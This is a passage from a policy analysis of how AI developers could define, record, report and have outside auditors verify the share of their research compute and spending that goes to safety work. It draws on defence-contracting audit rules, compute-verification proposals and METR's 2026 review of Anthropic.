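- Count models that the developer trained separately as separate models, even if they work together. A chat model and its safety filter are an example.
- Accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent altogether.
- Report only the best version of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months.

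The Forum wrote these rules for laws that use training compute as a proxy for what a finished model can do. Most of the exclusions make sense for that purpose. For example, repeating a calculation to save memory does not make the model more capable.

Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes and worry most about distillation, because the count can omit a teacher model such as DeepSeek's R1. Discarded versions can matter too, as the learning-rate trials for Olmo 3 showed. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use substantial compute to distill models, generate training data and teach models to reason, and regulations often fail to count it.

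The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have revised its advice. Its *Publications* list from September 2026 still gives the May 2024 date and shows no newer version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are stricter on some points. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. But the guidelines let developers exclude evaluations, red-teaming, exploratory research and the training of teacher models. Casper and colleagues had credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, so the final version is weaker on that point.

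The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent of the reported number, a margin large enough to matter in a spending share. If the fictional developer could apply that margin to its research compute, it could report a total of 42.3 million hours instead of 55 million, which would raise its safety share from 5.5 percent to 7.1 percent.

The Forum's chip-days method has a similar weakness because it leaves out utilisation. This is fairly harmless for a regulatory threshold, since it overstates the FLOPs and makes a model more likely to be covered. In a measure of safety's share of compute, however, it hides differences in utilisation between teams. If safety jobs used 5.5 percent of research GPU-hours at 10 percent utilisation, and all other research ran at 40 percent, safety would account for only 1.4 percent of the FLOPs.

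Unlike a training-compute rule, a safety spending report should count all research compute in its total, including failed experiments and models the company never released.

### Fixed totals, growing totals and the reporting period

A pledge also has to specify the date of the total it is measured against. Suppose the fictional developer promises 20 percent of its present compute, or 20 million GPU-hours a year, to safety. AI development budgets have grown two- to threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If the company's compute grows 2.5-fold each year, 20 million hours will be 8 percent of its total after one year and 3.2 percent after two. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a share of a fixed total of this kind, the compute it had secured by then.

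A fixed total can be honest, and it gives a safety team a budget it can plan around. But a company that uses one is promising a set amount and should say so. To promise that safety spending will keep pace with the rest of its research, the company has to recalculate the total every year.

The length of the reporting period also affects the percentage. Over a year, the developer's research averages about 1.06 million GPU-hours a week, of which about 58,000 go to safety. In the week before releasing a model, it might use 300,000 hours for safety tests. If it reported only that week, it could claim that 28 percent of its research compute went to safety, although the annual average is 5.5 percent.

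An annual average is harder to manipulate, but it can hide months with almost no safety work. Under an annual average, tests run in December to reach the required level also count the same as tests run before a release, when the results could still change the company's decision. Requiring the same share every week would be too strict, because a company might have to run pointless tests during a large training run. Quarterly figures alongside the annual one are a reasonable compromise, provided the company cannot choose which quarters to publish.

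### Which two measures are hardest to inflate together

Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, which are useful against a developer that wants to report low numbers. A company facing a spending minimum wants to report high numbers. It can raise both cost and compute by repeating tests, so using the two together is a poor check on inflated spending.

The table shows which measures each method raises, assuming that the company calculates FLOPs from measured utilisation.

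| Method | GPU-hours | FLOPs | Dollars | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving idle chips | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Counting old chips as equal to new ones | Yes | No | If all chips have the same internal price | No |
| Using interruptible hours | Yes | Yes | If the company charges full price | No |
| Repeating tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Raising the safety team's internal price | No | No | Yes | No |
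| Changing job titles | No | No | Yes, through salaries | Yes |

FLOPs and recorded staff time are the hardest pair of measures to inflate together. None of these methods raises both by much, and fewer of them work on FLOPs than on GPU-hours or dollars. A company could combine methods, for instance by repeating tests and relabeling some engineers as safety staff. But an auditor who knows who started each job could see that the relabeled engineers ran few of the safety jobs and that a handful of people ran most of the repeated tests.

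Measuring both FLOPs and staff time does not protect against relabelling a whole project as safety work. If a company moves 50 capability researchers and all their computing jobs into the safety category, both figures rise. Dealing with this requires a definition of safety work and evidence of what the project did.

Automation may also make comparing FLOPs with staff time less informative. If AI systems start designing and running safety experiments, FLOPs could rise while staff time falls, which is the same pattern that padding produces. An auditor would need to know how much of the compute went to AI systems doing research, and whether anyone reviewed their results.

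## Keeping records and writing a report that can be audited

Suppose the fictional developer reports that it used 3 million GPU-hours solely for safety. If it has fixed its definition, unit and total, a reader knows what the figure should mean, but an auditor still has to find out whether it is true. That is possible only under these conditions:

- A written definition states what counts.
- The company divides shared costs by a stated allocation rule and applies it the same way every time.
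- Staff record what a cost was for when it arises, not at the end of the year.
- An auditor can trace each total back to the jobs, invoices and timesheets behind it.
- The reported parts add up to a total that someone else can confirm, a check called reconciliation.
- The people who spend the money or use the chips do not have the final say over how to classify it.

US defence contracting has rules for all of these. The government often pays contractors their actual costs plus a fee, so a contractor that also has commercial customers gains by charging the government for some of the costs of serving them. The rules are therefore designed to catch overstated costs, which are also the main risk under a safety spending minimum.

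### What a contractor may charge

The main rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 31.2* (2026). The government accepts a cost only if it is reasonable, belongs to the contract, and complies with accounting standards, the contract's terms and the regulation's own limits. Those limits exclude many costs, such as souvenirs, corporate celebrations and the announcement of a new product. A contractor must also leave out any cost that arose only because of an excluded one, including staff time if the amount is material.

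A cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would have paid it. A cost is not presumed reasonable just because the contractor paid it, and if an official challenges it, the contractor has to justify it. The same rule would help limit padding, because a developer would have to explain why it needed to repeat a safety test.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a cost belongs to a contract if the contractor incurred it specifically for that contract. If the cost also benefits other work, the contractor can charge a share in proportion to the benefit. The contractor can also charge part of the cost of running the whole business, such as head-office expenses. A safety report should leave out these general business costs or show them separately, because American health insurers used such overhead to raise their medical loss ratios. *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025), part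 of a rewrite of the whole regulation, keeps the sections on allowability, reasonableness and allocability.

One of several consistency rules bars a contractor from charging a cost directly to a contract if it puts similar costs into a shared pool that the same contract also pays for. Suppose the fictional developer spends $10 million on data engineers. It charges $1 million directly to safety for the engineers who worked on safety projects, and divides the other $9 million among all research by GPU-hours. Safety uses 5.5 percent of those GPU-hours, so it is charged about $0.5 million more for engineers who worked on something else.

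The contractor also cannot remove items from the base, the quantity it uses to divide a shared cost. If the developer divided $10 million of shared costs over its 55 million research hours, safety's share for its 3 million hours would be $545,000. Leaving a training run of 15 million hours out of the base would raise that share to $750,000. A contractor must also pass on rebates, so a developer that gets a fifth of its cloud bill refunded should reduce the cloud costs it reports for safety along with those for its other work.

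The Cost Accounting Standards, a separate set of federal rules for larger contractors, have stricter consistency requirements. Standard 401 requires a contractor to record and report costs the same way it estimated them when bidding. Standard 402 prohibits charging similar costs both directly and through a pool, and standard 405 requires contractors to identify unallowable costs in their accounts. Many large contractors must also file a Disclosure Statement describing their accounting practices. If they later change a practice, they must give notice and calculate the effect on existing contracts.

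These standards are demanding, and the government has been applying them to fewer contracts. Reynolds, in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, reports an increase in the minimum contract value from $7.5 million to $35 million. Frontier developers spend far more than $35 million on compute, so the argument for exempting small contractors would not apply to them.

### Checking records while people remember

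The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contractors to keep records showing that they incurred each cost and that it belongs to the contract. An official can refuse to pay all or part of a cost that lacks adequate support. For salaries, the main record is the timesheet. Defence contractors need a timekeeping system that shows which work each employee did, and a second system that charges the wages to that work.

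A timesheet is easy to falsify, so the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits contractors for the US military, also checks labour as it happens. Its auditors compare what employees are doing with their job classifications and with the project they are charging their time to. DCAA says it does this because employees are more likely to remember recent events. A researcher can probably say what an experiment was for in the week it ran, but may have to guess ten months later.

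Different people also do different parts of the checking. DCAA's auditors report their findings, but under DFARS, the defence supplement to the federal rules, a contracting officer decides whether to approve the contractor's accounting system. Inside the company, an employee who enters hours should not also be able to approve corrections to them.

### What auditors find wrong

Contractors often fail these checks in ordinary ways. Joseph (2024), in *Analysis of DFARS 252.242-7006 Accounting System Administration Significant Deficiencies*, studied 39 cases from one US region between the 2020 and 2022 fiscal years. Auditors had reported serious faults in each contractor's accounting system, and Joseph counted 132 findings. The most common were:

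| Problem | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that did not match the cost accounts or broke billing terms | 32 | 24% |
| Weak internal controls in general | 18 | 14% |
| Failure to supply required cost information | 14 | 11% |
| Unallowable costs left in claims | 11 | 8% |
| Timekeeping | 9 | 7% |
| Charging labour to the wrong work | 9 | 7% |

One lapse could produce several findings. The sample also contained only contractors with known faults, so it cannot show how common these problems are among contractors generally.

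Anyone designing a system to record compute use can learn from these failures in timekeeping. Some timekeeping systems kept no record of changes made after a supervisor approved a timesheet, and some labour reports did not match the payroll. Other systems rejected hours beyond the employee's normal schedule, so anyone who worked late had to leave time out. If a menu for labelling compute jobs offered only "safety" and "capability", researchers would similarly have to mislabel work that had both purposes.

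An audit can lead contractors to withdraw large sums before it produces any formal finding. In its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025), DCAA reported that it had examined $255.7 billion of costs contractors had already incurred and objected to $760 million, or 0.3 percent. Contractors withdrew another $4.2 billion, more than five times as much. Some removed costs knowing that an audit was coming, which supports DCAA's view that the withdrawals are evidence of deterrence. Others did so only after an auditor had questioned the cost, and the total does not separate the two.

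Auditors' objections often fail as well. In the 2024 fiscal year, contracting officers upheld only 31.4 percent, by value, of the objections to incurred costs that they settled. Reynolds puts the share at 42.6 percent for 2025. Some of the rest may have been the auditors' errors, and others may have been conceded in negotiation. A regulator should therefore not assume that every GPU-hour an auditor questions is false.

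### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that a report meets stated criteria. The Defense Contract Audit Agency's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* says the agency's work, which covered $788.4 billion of contract costs that year, gives what auditors call "reasonable assurance" that costs comply with the rules.

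ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The practitioner then gives a positive conclusion, for example that the company prepared its report in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is worded negatively: nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong.

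For the developer's 3 million GPU-hours, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance would probably test the labelling system, trace a sample of jobs to the logs and redo the reconciliation. One giving limited assurance might mostly interview staff and look for odd changes between months. Limited assurance is therefore weak evidence against relabelling, since anyone who had relabelled jobs would be among those answering the questions. It is still reasonable for a company's first report or for figures that depend heavily on estimates.

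A practitioner can give either kind of assurance only if the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, which a definition of safety spending could fail in different ways:

- **Relevance:** the criteria help readers make decisions. A count of employees with "safety" in their job titles would do little for a regulator who wants to know about research.
- **Completeness:** they do not leave out anything that could reasonably affect those decisions. A safety share with no rule for the total would fail.
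- **Reliability:** different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results. "Work that makes AI go well" would fail.
- **Neutrality:** they are free from bias. A company that chose a different allocation rule for each activity to get the highest figure would fail.
- **Understandability:** readers can tell what the conclusion means.

The criteria must also be available to the report's readers, so a company could not publish an assured figure while keeping its definition secret.

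Even established criteria can be too vague. The US military judges contractors' accounting systems by 18 criteria. According to Joseph, an expert panel on defence purchasing considered them subjective and immeasurable, and recommended replacing them with seven. If auditors still have this problem after decades of checking dollars and timesheets, the first auditors of safety spending will have it too, and their early disagreements should lead to clearer definitions.

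### What company accounts already disclose

A listed company's audited accounts already include its total research and development costs. Under US accounting rules, companies generally treat these costs as an expense when they incur them, and must disclose the total for each year, but they do not have to break it down by purpose.

A new US accounting standard will require public companies to give more detail about their expenses. ASU 2024-03, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in November 2024, requires them to break down the main expense lines in their income statements in a note to the accounts. For each line, the note must show certain types of cost, including employee compensation, depreciation, and the amortisation of intangible assets. The standard applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and to interim periods beginning after 15 December 2027. Companies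 that report by calendar year must therefore comply from their 2027 annual accounts and their 2028 quarterly reports.

The new note will break down costs by what the company bought, not why. If the fictional developer were publicly listed, the note would show how much of its $200 million research expense went on pay and how much on depreciation of its own chips. Its $11 million of safety spending would be spread across both. The cost of chips rented from a cloud provider would usually fall into a remainder that the company only has to describe in words. A line for safety spending would therefore be an additional disclosure, and privately held developers would need a separate obligation because the standard does not apply to them.

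The accounts still help an auditor, because another audit firm has already examined the research total. The safety report can start from that total and explain any difference. One difference will be monitoring, which companies would normally record as a cost of serving customers rather than as research.

### Recording the purpose of each job

The log of jobs that ran on the chips is the equivalent of a timesheet for compute. Companies already keep such logs to share their clusters among teams. To support a safety figure, the logs need the following additions.

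The software that assigns jobs to chips should refuse any job submitted without a valid project code. Slurm, a widely used program of this kind, can already reject jobs that do not name a recognised account. The code leads to a written project plan and the person responsible, which gives the auditor a starting point. Researchers sometimes reserve chips for a day and use them for several projects, so the software should ask for a new code when the work changes.

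The researcher labels the purpose of the work from a short list, such as safety research, safety testing, mixed purpose, other research or serving customers, and adds a sentence explaining the choice. The explanation should be specific enough for an auditor to check against later events, such as "Test whether the model can find flaws in banking software; the result decides whether we restrict that feature at release" rather than just "Safety evaluation". Someone outside the research teams, whose pay does not depend on the share of spending labeled as safety, should have the final say over the label.

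That person cannot read millions of labels. When contractors use sampling to find unallowable costs, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires an unbiased sample that an auditor can verify, and a separate review of large or high-risk items. The developer could similarly review every safety job over 10,000 GPU-hours and a random sample of the rest, and an outside assessor could later draw its own sample. The labels should cover the whole year, because a company that labels jobs for only one week, as Anthropic did for one of its figures, has to assume that the week was typical.

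A company can use hashes to make changes to its job log detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes completely if anyone changes a single character. Each log entry would include the hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry would break the match with every later entry. The company could hide the change by recalculating the later hashes, so it should send the latest hash to an outside party every day, which reveals nothing about the jobs themselves. This method won't detect a false label that a researcher entered originally, or a job that was never logged.

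**Monthly reconciliation.** Missing jobs show up when the company compares its log with the chips it had. Suppose the developer owns 10,000 chips and rents more from a cloud provider. In a 30-day month, its records show:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Owned chips (10,000 × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Cloud invoices | 1,400,000 |
| **Available** | **8,600,000** |
| Jobs in the log | 8,200,000 |
| Idle time and maintenance | 370,000 |
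| **Unexplained** | **30,000** |

The gap is only 0.3 percent of the total but 12 percent of the 250,000 hours the developer uses for safety in an average month, so an auditor should judge it against the safety figure. The cloud invoices are the more reliable half of the check because the provider has its own copy. For owned chips, the auditor can compare the reported number with purchase records and count the machines.

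When a developer pays to use another company's model, it may have no GPU-hours to record, but Casper and colleagues note that the price is clear and an auditor can verify it. The developer should report these purchases in dollars and label any conversion into compute as an estimate.

Reconciliation cannot detect relabelling, which leaves the total unchanged.

Researchers sometimes mislabel jobs, and experiments change direction, so the company has to allow labels to be changed. The original label should stay in the log, with a new entry giving the new label, the date, the reason, and who requested and approved the change. An auditor can then add up the hours moved into and out of safety. Correcting honest mistakes should move some jobs in each direction, so it would be suspicious if nearly all the changes raised the safety figure and were made in the last weeks of December.

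Keeping these records would mainly take researchers' time. If a label takes 20 seconds and the developer's staff submit 200,000 jobs a year, labelling takes about 1,100 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. Labelling repeated jobs automatically would reduce this, but the developer should have someone confirm those labels whenever the project plan changes.

### A one-page report

With such records, the fictional developer could publish the kind of itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend. The example below uses the developer's earlier figures and adds invented ones where necessary. It includes both FLOPs and staff time, which are hard to inflate at the same time.

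**Safety spending report, year to 31 December**

*Work done solely for safety*

| | GPU-hours (millions) | FLOPs (× 10²⁴) | Staff (person-years) | Cost ($ millions) | GPU-hours last year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 2.0 | 1.8 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **2.2** | **20** | **11** | **2.3** |
| All research | 55.0 | 59 | 300 | 200 | 40.0 |
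| **Share of research** | **5.5%** | **3.7%** | **6.7%** | **5.5%** | **5.8%** |

*Estimated extra cost of safety in mixed-purpose work (not included above)*

| | GPU-hours (millions) | Range (millions) | Basis of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.8 | Small training runs with and without safety data |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Comparison with protection of other company secrets |
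| Monitoring during use | 4.0 | 3.0 to 4.6 | Total, less ordinary fraud and spam checks |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **3.7 to 7.1** | |

*Notes*

- **Definition:** A job counts as safety work if a plan written beforehand names a harm from the published list and a decision that depends on the result.
- **Allocation rules:** The first table uses the sole-purpose rule and the second uses the extra-cost rule. Neither includes head-office overhead.
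- **Units:** GPU-hours cover running jobs only, all on H100 chips. FLOPs use measured utilisation. Every team pays $2 per GPU-hour.
- **Reconciliation:** Owned chips supplied 87.6 million GPU-hours and cloud invoices show 17.4 million, for a total of 105 million. Logged jobs used 100 million (55 million for research and 45 million for customers), and idle time and maintenance took 4.6 million. The other 0.4 million are unexplained. Research cost agrees with the audited accounts.
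- **Changes since last year:** Generating prompts for red-teaming now counts as testing, which added 0.1 million hours. Under last year's rule, the total would be 2.9 million hours, or 5.3 percent of research.
- **Relabelled jobs:** Staff moved 120,000 hours into safety and 40,000 out of it after the jobs had run.
- **Disputed items, not in any total:** The company believes that 2 million preference-training hours that served usefulness and safety equally should count. It also believes that 0.3 million hours of scalable-oversight research should count, although the work raised mathematics scores. The internal reviewer disagreed in both cases.
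- **Assurance:** Reasonable for the first table and the reconciliation, and limited for the estimates.

A company would probably prefer to announce that its safety compute rose by 30 percent. The report supports that claim, but it also shows that the rise was 26 percent under the old rule and that safety's share of research fell. An auditor could also ask why the figure is 5.5 percent of GPU-hours but 3.7 percent of FLOPs. Here the cause might just be that tests have lower utilisation, which the auditor could confirm from the job log.

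The range for the mixed-purpose work comes from adding all the low estimates and all the high ones, so it is wider than the true uncertainty if the errors are independent. This method is sensible for a first report because the same optimistic assumptions could easily affect all three estimates. If a regulator set a minimum that included this work, it should use the low end of the range. The company would then have a reason to improve its estimates by running better comparisons, which would be the only honest way to get credit for more of the work.

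## Checking the reported figure from outside

A regulator who receives a report like this one has only the company's word that it is accurate. To check a figure in GPU-hours, the regulator has to find out how much compute the company used, what kind of computation it did, and what the work was for. Outsiders can measure the amount fairly well and roughly identify the kind of computation. The hardware holds almost no evidence of what the work was for, so someone has to judge that by reading the records of individual jobs.

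### How much compute there was

Cloud invoices are the easiest evidence to trust, because another company issues them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, for billing. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter.

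A provider can convert a customer's chip-hours into FLOPs using the formula given earlier and an assumed utilisation. If the customer left some chips idle, the result is only an upper limit. For a more precise figure, the provider can measure what the chips did from their built-in counters, traffic between machines and power consumption. It would have to tell customers in its terms of service that it collects this information.

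Invoices would cover only a sixth of the fictional developer's compute, because the rest comes from its own 10,000 chips. An inspector can check the company's purchase records and machine count for those chips against the chip maker's sales. A company facing a spending minimum gains by leaving chips out of the total. If the developer hid 2,000 chips that it used only for ordinary research, its reported research compute would fall from 55 million hours to 37.5 million, and its safety share would rise from 5.5 percent to 8 percent.

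An electricity meter can show whether the chips were working. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 kilowatts when idle. The developer's 10,000 chips then draw 14 megawatts at full use and 5 megawatts at rest. If the meter averages 9.5 megawatts over a month, the chips were busy about half the time:

(9.5 − 5) ÷ (14 − 5) = 50 percent

If the job log shows the chips busy 95 percent of the time and the power reading doesn't match, either the log or the assumed power figures must be wrong. Heim and colleagues warn that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done, so an inspector should first take readings while the site's own chips run known jobs. Even a perfect reading covers only total electricity use, so the developer could double its safety figure by relabelling jobs without changing the reading.

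These checks are weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google, or close partners, as OpenAI and Microsoft were when Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal. The proposal would apply the same record-keeping to chips that a company provides to itself. This would close an obvious loophole, but the company's internal bills would not be independent evidence.

### What kind of computation it was

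Cloud providers can also infer something about a customer's work without seeing any code or data. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement (further training on a smaller dataset) and deployment (running the finished model). They expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchange little data with the internet. Commercial providers told the researchers in interviews that they often collect such information already to make their services run better.

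In one study, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model designs an AI job was using. This would probably be harder in real data centres, because researchers have mostly tested jobs they ran themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. With a 5 percent error rate, the software would misclassify 5 million of the fictional developer's 100 million hours, which is more than all of the developer's sole-purpose safety work.

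Classification is more useful for checking the research total than for checking safety tests. If the developer recorded 10 million hours of training as "serving customers" to shrink its research total, the traffic patterns could expose it. Safety tests are harder to identify because running a finished model on test questions looks much like running it for customers. A company can also disguise its work, though this usually reduces performance. Heim and colleagues compare such disguises to criminals splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to avoid automatic reporting.

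Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a stronger check. He designed it for governments that want to enforce limits on large training runs, including against rival states that try to cheat. It would work as follows:

1. Firmware, the software built into each chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
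3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips, and the developer matches each snapshot to a transcript. They compare hashes, so the developer does not have to hand over the model.
4. The inspector and the developer verify, by recomputing, that training from the transcript would have produced the snapshot.
5. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a secret stock and declare only part of it.

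A small sample is enough to find a large hidden run. If the run used 5 percent of the chips and left a snapshot on each, a random sample of 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one chip the run used.

This method would catch a company that invented a safety training run or greatly exaggerated its size. The transcript would also contain the training data, so an inspector could tell a run on refusals from a run on mathematics problems. But testing a model does not change its weights, so the snapshots would look the same whether the company ran a safety test once or fifty times.

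Neither proposal described a finished system. Shavit called his a high-level design and left several technical problems open. He pointed out that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually allow more detailed checks. This technique uses secure hardware to let a customer prove that a particular program ran without revealing the code or data. Chips such as the H100 already include this hardware, but in 2024 the technique's developers had not fully validated it in commercial data centres.

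### Why the hardware cannot settle purpose

Suppose a developer spends 10,000 GPU-hours testing whether its new model can find flaws in banking software. The invoice confirms the hours, and the traffic patterns suggest that a finished model was answering questions. Confidential computing might one day prove exactly which test the company ran and what the model scored. But none of this evidence would show whether the company ran the test to decide if it should restrict the model or to get a good score for its marketing.

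Shavit similarly notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the runs "at most differ in the code and data they use". In preference training, even the code and data can be the same whether the goal is safety or usefulness. To learn what a job was for, an assessor has to look at what the company planned and what it did with the result.

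### A sampling audit

A large developer runs too many jobs for an outside assessor to read them all. The assessor can instead read a random sample and estimate how much of the reported total a full review would confirm.

Suppose a company reports 10 million GPU-hours of safety work, spread over 50,000 jobs. The assessor draws a sample of 200 jobs, giving each job a chance proportional to its hours. To do this, the assessor can number the hours from 1 to 10 million, pick 200 numbers at random, and review the job that each hour belongs to. Each pick is then 1,000 times as likely to select a job of 20,000 hours as a job of 20 hours. If every job had the same chance, the sample would probably be mostly small jobs, and the assessor could miss the few large ones that make up most of the total.

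Each draw represents an equal number of hours, so the share of draws that reviewers reject is an estimate of the share of hours that the company should not have counted. If they reject 30 of the 200:

overstatement = 30 ÷ 200 = 15 percent

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

95 percent interval = 15 ± (1.96 × 2.5) ≈ 10 to 20 percent

The best estimate is that 8.5 million of the 10 million hours stand, and the plausible range is about 8 to 9 million.

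The margin depends on the number of jobs drawn and hardly at all on the size of the company, so a sample of 200 would be equally precise for a company that reported 100 million hours. Halving the margin takes four times as many jobs. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every job, going from 200 jobs to 800 raises the work from 800 hours to 3,200. The assessor could start with 200 jobs and draw more only if the result is close to a figure that matters. For example, if the company had pledged 8.3 million hours, the assessor could not tell from the first 200 jobs whether it had kept the pledge.

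Reviewers need to check jobs of more than 50,000 hours separately, as in the company's own checks, because 200 draws would select each of them more than once on average. Reviewers can also reject part of a job. If half of a job served only to improve the product, the job counts as half a rejection.

The assessor should draw the sample only after the company has closed its log for the year. If staff learned earlier which jobs would be sampled, they could improve the explanations for those 200 and leave the others as they were. The assessor can use the daily hashes the company sent to an outside party to confirm that nobody has edited the log since.

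### When reviewers disagree or make mistakes

The interval of 10 to 20 percent covers only the luck of the draw, and assumes that the reviewers judged every job correctly. Suppose two reviewers read the 200 jobs independently and reach these verdicts:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 160 | 10 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 10 | 20 |

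They agree on 180 jobs, or 90 percent, which sounds excellent. But each accepts 85 percent of the jobs, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. The expected agreement by chance is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance. The overstatement is 10 percent if the assessor rejects only the jobs that both reviewers rejected, and 20 percent if one rejection is enough. Disagreement between reviewers creates as much doubt here as sampling does. A third reviewer could decide the 20 disputed jobs, but the assessor should still publish the original disagreement, because a low kappa usually means that the definition of safety work is too vague.

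Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The assessor can measure this by adding some jobs whose purpose is already known. Suppose these show that reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of real safety jobs and correctly reject 80 percent of mislabelled ones. If *m* is the true share of mislabelled hours, then

0.15 = 0.05 × (1 − *m*) + 0.80 × *m*

which gives *m* ≈ 13 percent. The corrected estimate is that about 8.7 million hours stand instead of 8.5 million. The correction is small in this example, but it would be much larger if the reviewers were less reliable.

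Reviewers may also be too quick to count a job as safety work because a well-known safety team ran it, a case of the "safety by association" described earlier. To prevent this, the assessor can remove the names and labels and mix in jobs that the company recorded as other research. If reviewers accept many of those as safety work too, either they are too lenient or the company has under-reported. A plan that names a harm still reveals the company's label, so reviewers could first judge a technical description of the job and read the plan only after writing down their verdict.

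### Relabelling that survives the review

None of these checks works well if the company writes its records to pass the audit. A manager could take an ordinary capability experiment, add a plan that names a harm from the published list, and run it as before. Suppose a company relabelled 2 million of its 10 million hours like this, and reviewers recognised only a quarter of them. They would report an overstatement of about 5 percent, when the true figure was 20 percent.

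The assessor has to look beyond the job record to tell whether a project reported as safety work really was. For example, the project's plan may say that the company will restrict a feature if the model fails a test. If the model failed and nobody discussed a restriction, the plan was probably written for the auditor. The assessor can also check who opened the results, whether a product team used the trained model, and whether the same people ran the same project last year under another label.

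The same questions can expose padding, which reviewers who ask only about purpose would accept.

Tracing a job's consequences takes days, so an assessor might do it for 20 of the 200 jobs, chosen at random. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate, but the company would not know in advance which jobs it had to defend.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

This kind of audit requires access to private records, and job plans can reveal unreleased models and research methods. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators in private, or to outside assessors under nondisclosure agreements.

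They recommend that a company disclose what share of the compute it uses to run models for its own staff goes to models that do sensitive work, such as AI research. The company would average this share over the month before publication. An assessor should see figures for the whole year, since a company could time its report to follow a favorable month.

The closest precedent for an audit of safety spending comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, Anthropic provided test results for unreleased models, internal forecasts, interviews with staff, and figures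 for the training compute used in each area.

That breakdown of compute is close to what an assessor of safety spending would need, although METR used it for a different purpose. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Someone who could see only Anthropic's published material would have found it very hard to rule out that explanation.

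METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An assessor of a spending report could similarly compare the published figure with what managers told each other.

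The review also shows how confidentiality can undo some of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing, but it acknowledged that the public still has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

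His argument is somewhat persuasive for research methods, but much less so for the results of a spending audit. Competitors would learn little from knowing that reviewers rejected 30 of 200 jobs. Before the work begins, the company and the assessor should agree on a short list of facts that the company cannot redact, including the definition, the reported total, the number of jobs sampled, the number rejected and how often reviewers disagreed. Codenames can protect some of the rest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR codenames for its unreleased models that differed from those it used internally.

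METR's experience also suggests that short visits are risky. Its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detail, and after 11 weeks it was still not confident in its answer. Interviews were of limited help with quantities. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff can probably explain what a job was for much better than they can estimate how many hours their team used.

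METR had less access in earlier reviews, but they show that an invited assessor can still reach an unwelcome verdict. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

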